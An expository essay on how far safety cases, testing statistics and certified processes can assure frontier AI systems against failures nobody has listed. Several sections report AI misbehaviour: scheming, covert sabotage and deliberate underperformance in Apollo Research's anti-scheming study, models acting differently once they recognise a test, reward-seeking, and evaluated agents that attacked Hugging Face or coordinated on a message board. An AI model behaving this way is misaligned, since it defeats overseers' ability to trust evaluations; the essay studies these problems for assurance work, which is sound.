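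Other philosophers have answered van Fraassen differently. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, finds Lipton's reply unconvincing and argues that the justification for an explanation doesn't come from comparing it with rivals. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations of Inference to the Best Explanation*, keeps the comparison but allows it only once people have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which they tend to have only relatively late in an inquiry. Davey's rule makes something like the linking premise a condition of drawing the conclusion. That condition would be hard to meet for frontier AI, where developers are still finding behaviour that their evaluations missed.

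### Alternatives nobody had conceived

Van Fraassen's argument shows that a better explanation might be missing from the list, but it gives no reason to expect that one is. Kyle Stanford offered a reason in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). As Votsis summarises the book, scientists throughout history have failed to conceive of theories that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theories they held.

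In 1859, astronomers reported that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and they then looked for an unseen planet or other undiscovered matter near the Sun. Physicists now explain the discrepancy with Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. If the astronomers had eliminated all but one of the hypotheses on their list, the remaining one would still have been wrong.

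Stanford criticizes eliminative inference, in which people reach a conclusion by ruling out all its competitors. A safety case that rules out listed failures one by one has this form. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, traces the worry about overlooked alternatives to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

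The historical record gives reason to expect omissions in the fields Stanford studied, the most fundamental parts of science. It doesn't show how often engineers miss a failure, or how much harm the missed failures do. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* raises the further objection that nobody has defined precisely which unconceived alternatives are relevant. This problem is easier for safety engineers, because an unlisted failure is relevant if it could push the risk above the threshold.

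They could also copy Stanford's method by checking how often past analyses of similar systems missed serious failures. The count should include failures that a better analysis would have caught, since those cause accidents too.

### A probability for "none of the above"

In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, new evidence can rule out possibilities on a list, leaving the rest to share their probability, but it can't add new ones. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) worked out in *Reverse Bayesianism* how a rational person's beliefs should change when the list grows. One of their examples is Columbus, who could have considered sinking, turning back or reaching India when he set sail, but not finding a continent he had never heard of.

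Karni and Vierø use axioms about preferences to derive the rule that a newly discovered possibility takes its probability proportionally from the old ones. The conservationist followed this rule when she learned that the moth might become a pest. Her probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 became 0.855 and 0.095, still in the ratio nine to one. The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should receive, and it applies only after the discovery. Until then, the people in this model are certain that their list is complete, even if they have been surprised before.

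Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, removed that certainty by adding the outcome "none of the above". In their model, a state of the world specifies what each available act would lead to. Two acts and two known outcomes give 2² = 4 states. Adding "none of the above" gives 3² = 9, and in five of these at least one act leads to an outcome the person can't describe. If the person then discovers a third outcome, there are 4² = 16 states, of which seven include an outcome the person can't describe.

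So the discovery has raised the number of incompletely described states from five to seven. These are counts, not probabilities, and the person may feel more ignorant after a discovery, less ignorant, or neither. Explorers who mapped a new region left less of the Earth to find, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA raised new questions. A developer who finds a new kind of failure therefore can't assume that there is one fewer left to find. The model covers only unknown outcomes. Karni and Vierø left the anticipation of new acts, which would include better designs, for later work.

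Steele and Stefánsson apply a similar idea to a plan to cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. They imagine a policy-maker who would prefer to go ahead in every event she can list. She also assigns some probability to a "subjective catch-all", a class of contingencies she suspects but can't yet describe. If she thinks the catch-all is probable enough and bad enough, she maximises expected utility by refusing. An option can therefore be the best in every listed case and still be the wrong choice by the chooser's own standards.

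Steele and Stefánsson show how to represent this kind of doubt, but their theory requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent, so one policy-maker could rationally give the catch-all a probability of 1% and another 30%. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) point out that people can't assign probabilities to possibilities they never imagine. Although this is true of each such possibility individually, a policy-maker can still judge the class as a whole by looking at how often similar projects brought surprises. Her answer will depend on which projects she counts as similar.

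### What a random search can guarantee

A team that distrusts its own imagination can have a computer generate the options. Suppose the computer draws designs independently from a fixed distribution, and the team can rank them without error. The probability that one draw misses the best 5% of the distribution is 0.95, so the probability that all of n draws miss it is 0.95ⁿ. With 59 draws, the chance that the best one lies in the top 5% is

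1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.951

Fifty-eight draws fall just short of 95%. The result is the same whether the distribution contains a thousand designs or infinitely many, and nobody has to list them.

A design in the top 5% can still be far from the best. Suppose 95% of the draws are designs with at least a 1-in-100 chance of a fatal accident each year. Nearly all the rest have a 1-in-1,000 chance, and one draw in a million is a design with a 1-in-10-million chance. The search will almost certainly return a design with a 1-in-1,000 chance, which is in the top 5% but 10,000 times as dangerous as the best design available. The team would need about three million draws to have a 95% chance of drawing the best one.

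The guarantee also covers only what the sampler can produce. A program that varies the dimensions of a petrol engine will never generate an electric motor, so the probability of missing the motor remains 1 however many samples the team takes. The team could learn more about the program's distribution from further samples, but it could not discover the omission from them, because they would look the same whether or not electric motors existed.

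### Why the winner disappoints

Real teams rank designs using estimates, which contain errors. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the top-ranked design therefore tends to look better than it is, even when no individual estimate is biased.

Suppose a team is choosing among three designs, each with a true value of zero. An evaluation adds a random error to each value, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each design's estimate is right on average, but the team picks the design with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error. The largest of three such errors averages 3/(2√π), so on average the chosen design looks about 0.85 standard deviations better than it is.

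The effect shrinks when the designs really differ, because the best one can then score highest by being better. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures, published after a reader pointed out an error in the simulation. The gaps and overestimates below are in standard deviations of the noise.

| Gap between the designs' true values | Winner's average overestimate | Overestimate as first published | Chance of picking the best design |
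|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

More candidates make the problem worse. With 59 equally good designs, the winner looks about 2.3 standard deviations better than it is. A wider search makes the team more likely to include a good design, but also more likely to choose one that scored well by luck.

A developer that trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score should therefore expect it to be less safe than its score suggests. Statisticians can correct for this with a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the versions as members of one population and pulls each score towards the average, more strongly when the scores are noisy. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used this method, and so did the blogger's own team in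 a paper that appeared a year later. The developer can also run new tests on the chosen version, since errors in those tests had no effect on the choice. Neither method helps with a failure that the tests don't cover, because every version's score leaves it out and more tests of the same kind will also miss it.

### Is an acceptable option enough?

Someone who builds safety cases could reply that this matters little, because a system only needs to be safe enough, not as safe as possible. Simon called choosing an option that is good enough "satisficing", and found that expert chess players do it. They seldom examine as many as 100 branches before moving, and they stop when they find a good enough move.

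The reply is mostly right about the choice between designs. A design that meets the threshold still meets it if a better design exists. A duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, like the one behind the British defence standard, does require some comparison with other designs, but only with practicable ones.

The list of failures is harder to do without. Whether a system is acceptable is an absolute question, so it can't be settled by a ranking. In Lipton's example, before prescribing a drug with serious side effects, a doctor needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is more likely to work than any other drug. In the RobotCorp example, the permitted probability of unacceptable harm was 1 in 10,000, or 10 in 100,000. Suppose the listed routes to harm add up to 6 in 100,000. The system is then acceptable only if the unlisted routes together add no more than 4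 in 100,000. The assurer doesn't have to name those routes, but she needs a reason to believe they stay within that limit.

Satisficing doesn't escape the optimiser's curse either. Suppose every design has a true safety of 0, and the developer's estimates have noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer tests one design after another and accepts the first with an estimate of at least 1, about one design in six will pass by luck. The accepted design will look about 1.5 standard deviations safer than it is, on average, and its true safety will be below the threshold, like that of every other design. A chess player who accepts bad moves can learn from losing and play again, but a developer can't set its standards by that kind of experience if the harm in question is a catastrophe.

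Even so, people can sometimes know that an option is acceptable without a complete list of failures. If a syringe pump's reservoir holds less of a drug than would harm the patient, no single filling can cause an overdose, even if the pump fails in a way that nobody has thought of. The size of the reservoir supplies the linking premise, because it limits how much of the drug any failure can deliver. This rules out only overdoses, and only while the staff use the right drug at the right strength. The pump can still harm a patient by delivering too little.

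A general-purpose model released for any use has no obvious equivalent of the small reservoir, but the developer has other options besides releasing the model to everyone or withholding it. Simon listed several ways people cope with uncertainty, including looking for more alternatives when all the ones they can see are risky. A developer could look for a narrower use in which something outside the model limits the damage it can do, and ask the assurer to accept only that use.

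## How much can testing show about unlisted failures?

An assurer who accepts a system without a complete list of its failures needs another reason to believe that the risk from unlisted failures stays within its limit. Random testing can provide one. Engineers run the system many times under the conditions in which people will use it and count every unacceptable outcome, including those caused by failures nobody thought of. They can then estimate the total risk directly, whether or not their list is complete.

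Testing works well for modest reliability targets but becomes impractical when the permitted failure rate is very low. It can also mislead when the tests differ from real use in ways that affect the system's behaviour.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the system fails on a single use. Suppose engineers test it n times, drawing each test at random from the expected uses, and the results are independent. The probability that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, they look for the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

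(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The random search through engine designs used the same arithmetic, in which 59 draws made an event with a 5% chance per draw very likely to appear. Similarly, 59 tests without a failure put an upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate.

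After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 in 10,000. If people then use the system 100 million times, the number of failures could be as high as

100,000,000 × 3/10,000 = 30,000

The system may be far safer than that, or even perfect, but the tests don't rule out 30,000 failures. If the engineers had seen one failure instead of none, the limit would have been about 4.7/n.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, at least 95 out of 100 such series of tests would have included a failure. The probability that this particular system meets the limit also depends on what the assurer had reason to believe before the tests.

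Engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 uses, and many of them could run that many. RobotCorp's objective is much harder to support by testing. It allows a 1-in-10,000 probability of unacceptable harm over three months, so each trial is three months of operation, and the company would need about 30,000 trials without such harm, or 7,500 years. Buhl and colleagues give the example of an objective that the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people be below one in ten million. Supporting it would take 30 million years of operation without such an event.

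### A billion hours

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, engineers would need 3 billion failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system.

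Butler and Finelli (1993) made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every 10 billion hours on average, and asked how long engineers would have to wait to see one failure. The middle column below extends their figures to a million copies, and the last column shows how long it would take to collect 3 billion clean hours.

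| Copies running at once | Average wait for one failure | Time to collect 3 billion clean hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 342,000 years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 34,200 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 34 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 years | 4 months |

Butler and Finelli thought that such systems would rarely be cheap enough to build more than ten copies. They also considered whether engineers could test less by finding and removing faults. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. Even if that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear (it matches the earlier figure by coincidence).

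Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In data from some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A system can therefore contain many unlisted failures that have almost no chance of appearing in any one test.

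Engineers could instead combine parts whose reliability can be tested. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours, and the computer takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that if the true rate of shared failures were one in 10 million hours, engineers would need more than 1,000 years of testing to have a reasonable chance of seeing one. A developer who has one AI model check another's work makes a similar assumption of independence, but the two may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

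Littlewood and Strigini also treat the question as one about belief. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of lasting another million is about 1 in 1,000. An observer who wants to conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that the program has an even chance of lasting a million must have been nearly that confident before the test began. That confidence would have to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how the programmers worked.

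None of this sets a fixed limit on what testing can show. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), written 20 years after they submitted the original paper, Littlewood and Strigini deny ever having proposed one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can pay for. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its most demanding level. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

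AI developers can run far more copies of their systems than the builders of flight computers could, and some could reach the last row of the table if computing time were the only obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini had already noted in 2011 that cheap computers made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts had moved to whether engineers could trust the simulation and the method for deciding whether each result is correct.

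### Do the tests match real use?

Random tests can put an upper bound on the failure rate only for the population they came from. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe systems such as self-driving cars as working in an "open context", an environment that engineers can't specify completely. Such an environment changes over time and includes conditions that nobody knew about. A general-purpose model's environment also includes people who deliberately look for inputs that make it fail.

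Even a small gap in coverage can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests, but 1% of its real uses are of a kind that the tests never included. The limit is 3 in 10,000 for the other 99%, while the tests put no limit on the failure rate in the remaining 1%. The overall limit is then

0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0103

or about 34 times as high as the rule of three suggests. More tests of the same kind would never bring it below 1%.

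Developers can make tests more like real use by recording what people do with earlier models, or by releasing a new model to a few users first. OpenAI learned more from limited use of its long-running model than from its evaluations. But when the potential harm is a catastrophe, developers can't test under real conditions, because a failed test would be the catastrophe. They have to use a simulation or a closed environment, and argue separately that the model would behave the same way outside it.

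The results must also be independent. If a team writes 100 scenarios and has a computer reword each one 100 times, it has 10,000 tests. But if the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the team learns about as much as it would from 100 tests, and the limit is closer to 3% than to 0.03%. The dependence was more direct in OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, where what one agent did could depend on what others had posted on their message board.

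### Recognising a failure

Random testing doesn't require a list of failure modes, but it does require someone to notice each failure. Suppose the reviewers, or the software that grades the tests, recognise a proportion d of the failures that occur. Then a clean record limits only the recognised failures, and the limit on the true rate is

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If the grader misses half the failures, the limit doubles. If it misses every failure of some kind, d is zero for that kind, and the tests put no limit on those failures.

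Technicians can test a syringe pump by weighing the fluid that comes out, and they will notice an overdose whatever caused it. An AI model's output may be code or advice that does harm only months later, so a grader has to predict the consequences. Someone must therefore decide in advance what a harmful output looks like, and an unlisted failure may not match that description. For example, OpenAI's staff saw the ExploitGym agents' message board in June but didn't classify it as a failure that mattered.

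### When the system changes

A record of failure-free use applies to the version of the system that was used. Littlewood and Strigini explain that trying to repair a fault may introduce a worse one, and that engineers can gain confidence in the repair only by running the program for a long time again. Strictly, the count of failure-free use restarts at zero after every change unless the engineers can show that the change was harmless. AI developers retrain their models and change the models' instructions and tools far more often than airlines replace flight software. If a developer makes such a change every month, it never has more than a month of failure-free use to count.

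A model's behaviour can also change within a single session. OpenAI had to train its long-running model to keep track of its instructions over long sessions, and short tests would not have revealed the need for this, however many were run.

### Evaluation awareness

Unlike a syringe pump, which behaves the same on a test bench as in a hospital, an AI model may recognise a test and act differently because of it. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and OpenAI measured it while studying a training method intended to prevent scheming.

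Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) covers two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers trained them on a narrow set of situations to cite and apply written rules against covert actions. They then ran 26 evaluations, which included chances to lie, sabotage work, or deliberately do badly on a test. They also counted how often the models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation.

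| Model | Covert actions, before and after training | Mentions of an evaluation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% → 0.3% | 0.9% → 5.5% |

The training seems to have worked very well, but the models also mentioned evaluations more often afterwards. In counterfactual tests, reasoning about an evaluation made o3 less likely to act covertly, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. If this affected only the samples that mention an evaluation, it could explain at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which o3's rate of covert actions fell. It could explain more if o3 sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it.

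Awareness of being tested also grew without any safety training. The researchers compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run aimed only at improving capabilities. Mentions of an evaluation rose from 2.0% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one. The researchers expected future models to recognise tests more often, but reported that models at the time often misjudged what a test was for, and sometimes misbehaved even when they guessed correctly.

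These figures are from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so an assurer can't use them to determine how often a 2026 model recognises a test. Apollo Research's more recent *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026) examines a related question, whether models are becoming better behaved or just better at doing what they believe a grader rewards. It reports that the reinforcement learning that developers use in production increases this reward-seeking.

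A simple correction to the rule of three is to discard the tests that the model recognised. If it recognised 20.6% of 10,000 tests, 7,940 would remain, and the limit would rise only from 3 in 10,000 to about 3.8 in 10,000. This works only if the model is equally likely to recognise any test, but it may be most likely to recognise those with an obvious temptation to misbehave. The remaining tests would then be mostly ordinary tasks, and their clean results would be weak evidence of how the model acts when it has a real opportunity to do harm.

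Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation, and their mistaken beliefs about its grader gave them a reason to continue.

### A certificate for a defined range of inputs

Some researchers have tried to get more from testing by narrowing the claim it must support. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set a maximum failure probability, δ, and a range of inputs, ε, over which the system must meet it. The developer then tests the system statistically and receives a certificate only if the upper limit on the failure rate is no higher than δ.

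Their example is a car's emergency brake, which uses a neural network to detect pedestrians in camera images. The developer takes a random set of images that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered versions of each, for instance with added glare. For every altered image, the developer records the network's confidence in the leading wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the developer can calculate how often a score would be high enough to cause a mistake, even if none was that high in the sample. Averaging over the images gives an overall failure rate, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error.

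The method counts any mistake it finds within the chosen range, whatever the cause, so the certificate covers some failures that nobody named. Levy and Perl state that it doesn't cover inputs outside the range, deliberate attacks, or "black swan" events unlike anything the model has met. Even within the range, random sampling may miss a small group of inputs that cause a catastrophic failure, so an unsafe system may receive a certificate.

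The example divides the permitted risk among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. An unlisted fourth condition would have no share of this risk budget and no tests. The example shows how the procedure would work but does not certify a real braking system.

Its target of one failure in a billion hours is well beyond the evidence. Levy and Perl point out that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. Treating the target as a rate per image, with 99% confidence, the margin of error is small enough only after

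ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

images, or 2.3 billion billion. A direct count of failures would need about 4.6 billion images, all clean, which is 500 million times fewer. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's limits are very conservative.

The assumption that scores follow a bell curve is another source of doubt. On small networks where the true values could be calculated exactly, the method's estimates were within 1% of them. For language models, the scores often fail the check for normality when the alterations are typing errors, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. In one comparison the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, but an error of that size would be more than a million times as large as a one-in-a-billion target. Butler and Finelli warned that a model that is accurate at moderate failure rates may not be accurate at extremely low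 ones.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

The rule of three treats every clean test alike. But a language model's output is partly random, so it may refuse the same dangerous request a thousand times and then comply. Two requests that it refused in testing can therefore carry very different risks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict failures that have not yet occurred.

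In one method, researchers choose a behaviour, such as explaining how to make chlorine gas. For each request in a test set, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows this behaviour. They then look at how the highest probability grows with the number of requests. In many cases, each tenfold increase in requests divides the logarithm of the highest probability by roughly the same factor.

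Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests succeeds once in a million attempts, or 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, or 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, the forecast is:

| Number of requests | Highest probability of success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
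| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no failures, but could still foresee failures at 100,000 requests. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest requests in the test set.

They tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, the method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Their method also forecast fairly accurately how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, although such answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

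The forecasts usefully extend testing to numbers of requests up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. They lack a guarantee like the rule of three's, because the trend may change beyond the data. Jones and colleagues also assume that the requests in testing and in use come from the same population, and they note that attackers may adapt.

Estimating a small probability for every request takes a lot of computing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs less computing in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then sample from this version and correct for the difference. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, they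 could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing.

Testing each request only once can miss harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small openly available model, answered each of 313 harmful requests once with its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request without intending to attack the model could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

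Both methods can reveal an unlisted route to a listed harm, because nobody has to know beforehand which request will produce it. Neither covers a harm that nobody has named, because Jones and colleagues have to specify the behaviour before measuring its probability, and Angell and colleagues need a judge to decide which answers are harmful. The unsafe version is also built from examples of known harms, so a different kind of failure may be as rare in its answers as in the original model's.

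## When can a certified process stand in for certified outcomes?

When testing can't show a low enough failure rate, assurers usually turn to evidence of how the developers worked. For decades, regulators of aircraft and industrial machinery have required developers to follow a demanding process, then accepted their software for uses in which nobody could have measured its failure rate.

People rarely write out the reasoning behind this practice. It needs four premises:

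1. The process prevents or catches dangerous failures at a known rate.
2. The developer followed the process for this system.
3. This system resembles those on which people established the rate.
4. The failures that escape are rare or mild enough to tolerate, or people can correct them in time.

If all four are true, the system is safe enough in its stated context. None of them requires a list of failure modes, so the argument is attractive for frontier AI. If 1 in 100 systems built by some process turn out to be dangerous, that figure includes systems that failed in ways nobody had imagined. A process with such a record would support a claim about outcomes much as random testing does, except that each trial would be a whole system.

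### More duties for more dangerous software

The standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, ties the amount of process to the harm a failure could do. It appeared in 2012, largely as a set of supplements to DO-178B, which dates from 1992. Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that engineers assign the software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft, and that this level determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

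| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| D | Minor | – | 28 |
| E | None | – | None |

One explanation of the one-in-a-billion figure is a simple budget. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten failure conditions that could be catastrophic. If none of these 100 conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a rate of only about

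1 / (10,000,000 × 100) = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour

The budget therefore assumes that someone has counted the failure conditions.

The objectives cover plans, reviews, tests and records that trace each requirement to the code. These are all ways of checking that the software is correct, meaning that it does what its requirements specify, and none of them measures how often it fails. Rushby calls this a conundrum because it's unclear how more evidence of correctness gives assurance of a lower failure rate.

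The general electronics standard, IEC 61508, has the same gap. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and its tables list the measures that developers should take at each level. Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, gives the reasoning behind such levels as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried". *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains that a safety function at SIL 4, the highest, may fail no more than once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. But engineers apply this target only to random hardware faults, such as a worn-out component. The standard classes every software fault as systematic and makes no explicit claim about how effective the software measures have to be.

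### Is the success rate known?

Aviation has the best record. According to Rushby, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error by 2011. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) add in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, in which engineers check that the specification and the finished system meet the safety requirements. The industry achieved this mainly with code reviews, testing and static analysis, in which a tool inspects code without running it.

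It is hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to the standard. Rushby lists other possible causes: investigators study every accident, aircraft designs change slowly, and the few companies that build these systems have long experience. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) suggests that much of DO-178B's benefit may come from the safety culture its strict demands encourage. If so, a company could meet every objective without that culture and get much less benefit.

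Comparing Levels A and B provides a small test of whether a stricter process produces safer software. The tolerable failure rate is 100 times lower at Level A, but the developer has to meet only one more objective, a testing criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). If a valve should open when the pressure is high and the pump is off, the tests must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the valve opens. The National Research Council cites a 2001 comparison by German and Mooney, who found no discernible difference in remaining defects between software certified to the two levels. The defects included serious ones that affected safety. Rushby partly defends MC/DC on the grounds that engineers have to derive the tests from the requirements, which forces them to write detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for. These benefits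 might not appear in a count of errors that the tests reveal.

Security certification has a worse record. Evaluators spent about three years and many millions of dollars certifying Microsoft's Windows 2000 under an international scheme called the Common Criteria. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities, though no one had yet certified it. Microsoft attributed the improvement to fewer coding errors, after its developers had analysed likely threats and run static analysis tools. These steps are also process, so process may still improve outcomes. But an assurer needs evidence about the particular activities, because an expensive certificate may reflect ones that make little difference.

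More data would help, but researchers can collect only so much. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating The Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, point out that good flight software should show no faults at its final assessment and no failures in service. Researchers therefore can't compare two standards by counting faults or failures. The record supports a claim that aviation's process removes nearly all dangerous coding errors, but it doesn't give a rate for every cause of failure.

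### From a process to a probability

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, agree that engineers have no scientific basis for deriving a failure rate from a list of precautions. But they argue that evidence of a good process can support a probability p that the software is free of faults. The precautions are meant to avoid faults, and developers of simple software may avoid them all. Software with no faults never fails, however long people use it. A "fault" here means a defect that would make the software violate its safety requirements in the context where people will use it, so a misspelt menu doesn't count.

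Suppose that faulty software would fail each demand with probability f, and that the demands are independent. The probability of surviving n demands is

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that there are no faults. The second is the chance that there are faults but none has caused a failure yet. With p = 0.9, f = 0.001 and 100 demands, the result is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.905 ≈ 0.99

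Over 10,000 demands, faulty software would almost certainly fail, so the second term nearly vanishes and the result is about 0.90. It never falls below 0.9 for any number of demands. To be equally confident about 10,000 demands from testing alone, engineers would need to show a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, that takes about 300,000 tests without a failure.

The other 10% is a risk that every copy shares. If the software is faulty, we should expect about 100,000 failures in 100 million uses. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that the public would accept flight software with a 90% chance of being fault-free if the other 10% meant a 1% chance of a crash on each flight. Assurers would want evidence about f as well as p.

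Rushby combines the two numbers for a single demand:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that protection software is imperfect, meaning that it could at some point cause a safety failure, even one that its written requirements allow. They therefore require enough testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If they accepted that its development process left only a 1-in-10 chance of imperfection, they could accept a tested failure rate of 1 in 100. By the rule of three, that would reduce the testing from about 3,000 failure-free demands to 300.

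Aviation does the opposite. It takes no credit for a low failure rate in imperfect software, so the process has to make imperfection itself extremely improbable. Rushby doubts that it achieves one in a billion. From incidents in which software was involved, he puts the overall failure rate at perhaps 1 in 10 million hours, or worse. Testing of whole aircraft may limit the failure rate of imperfect software to 1 in 1,000. Since

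10⁻⁷ = 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴

the process for Level A may leave about a 1-in-10,000 chance of imperfection. If this rough estimate is right, the process achieves a great deal, but 100,000 times less than the target implies.

### Adding a record of clean use

In practice, nobody knows f. Strigini and Povyakalo avoid having to guess it by assuming the worst, a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose the software has already survived t demands. Its chance of surviving another m is

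[p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ᵗ⁺ᵐ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ᵗ]

If f is high, faulty software would have failed already, so the clean record is strong evidence that there are no faults. If f is tiny, a fault hardly matters. The lowest chance of survival comes from a value in between, and an assurer who uses that value can't be too optimistic about f. For long records, the formula gives these minimum chances of survival:

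| Future use, as a multiple of clean past use | If p = 0.5 | If p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 59.6% | 92.7% |
| 100 | 51.6% | 90.5% |

A carmaker that starts with p = 0.5 and sees its fleet run for a year without a failure can therefore be at least 82.8% confident of a second year without one. Confidence falls back towards p as the prediction extends further into the future, because the past use becomes small compared with the future use being predicted.

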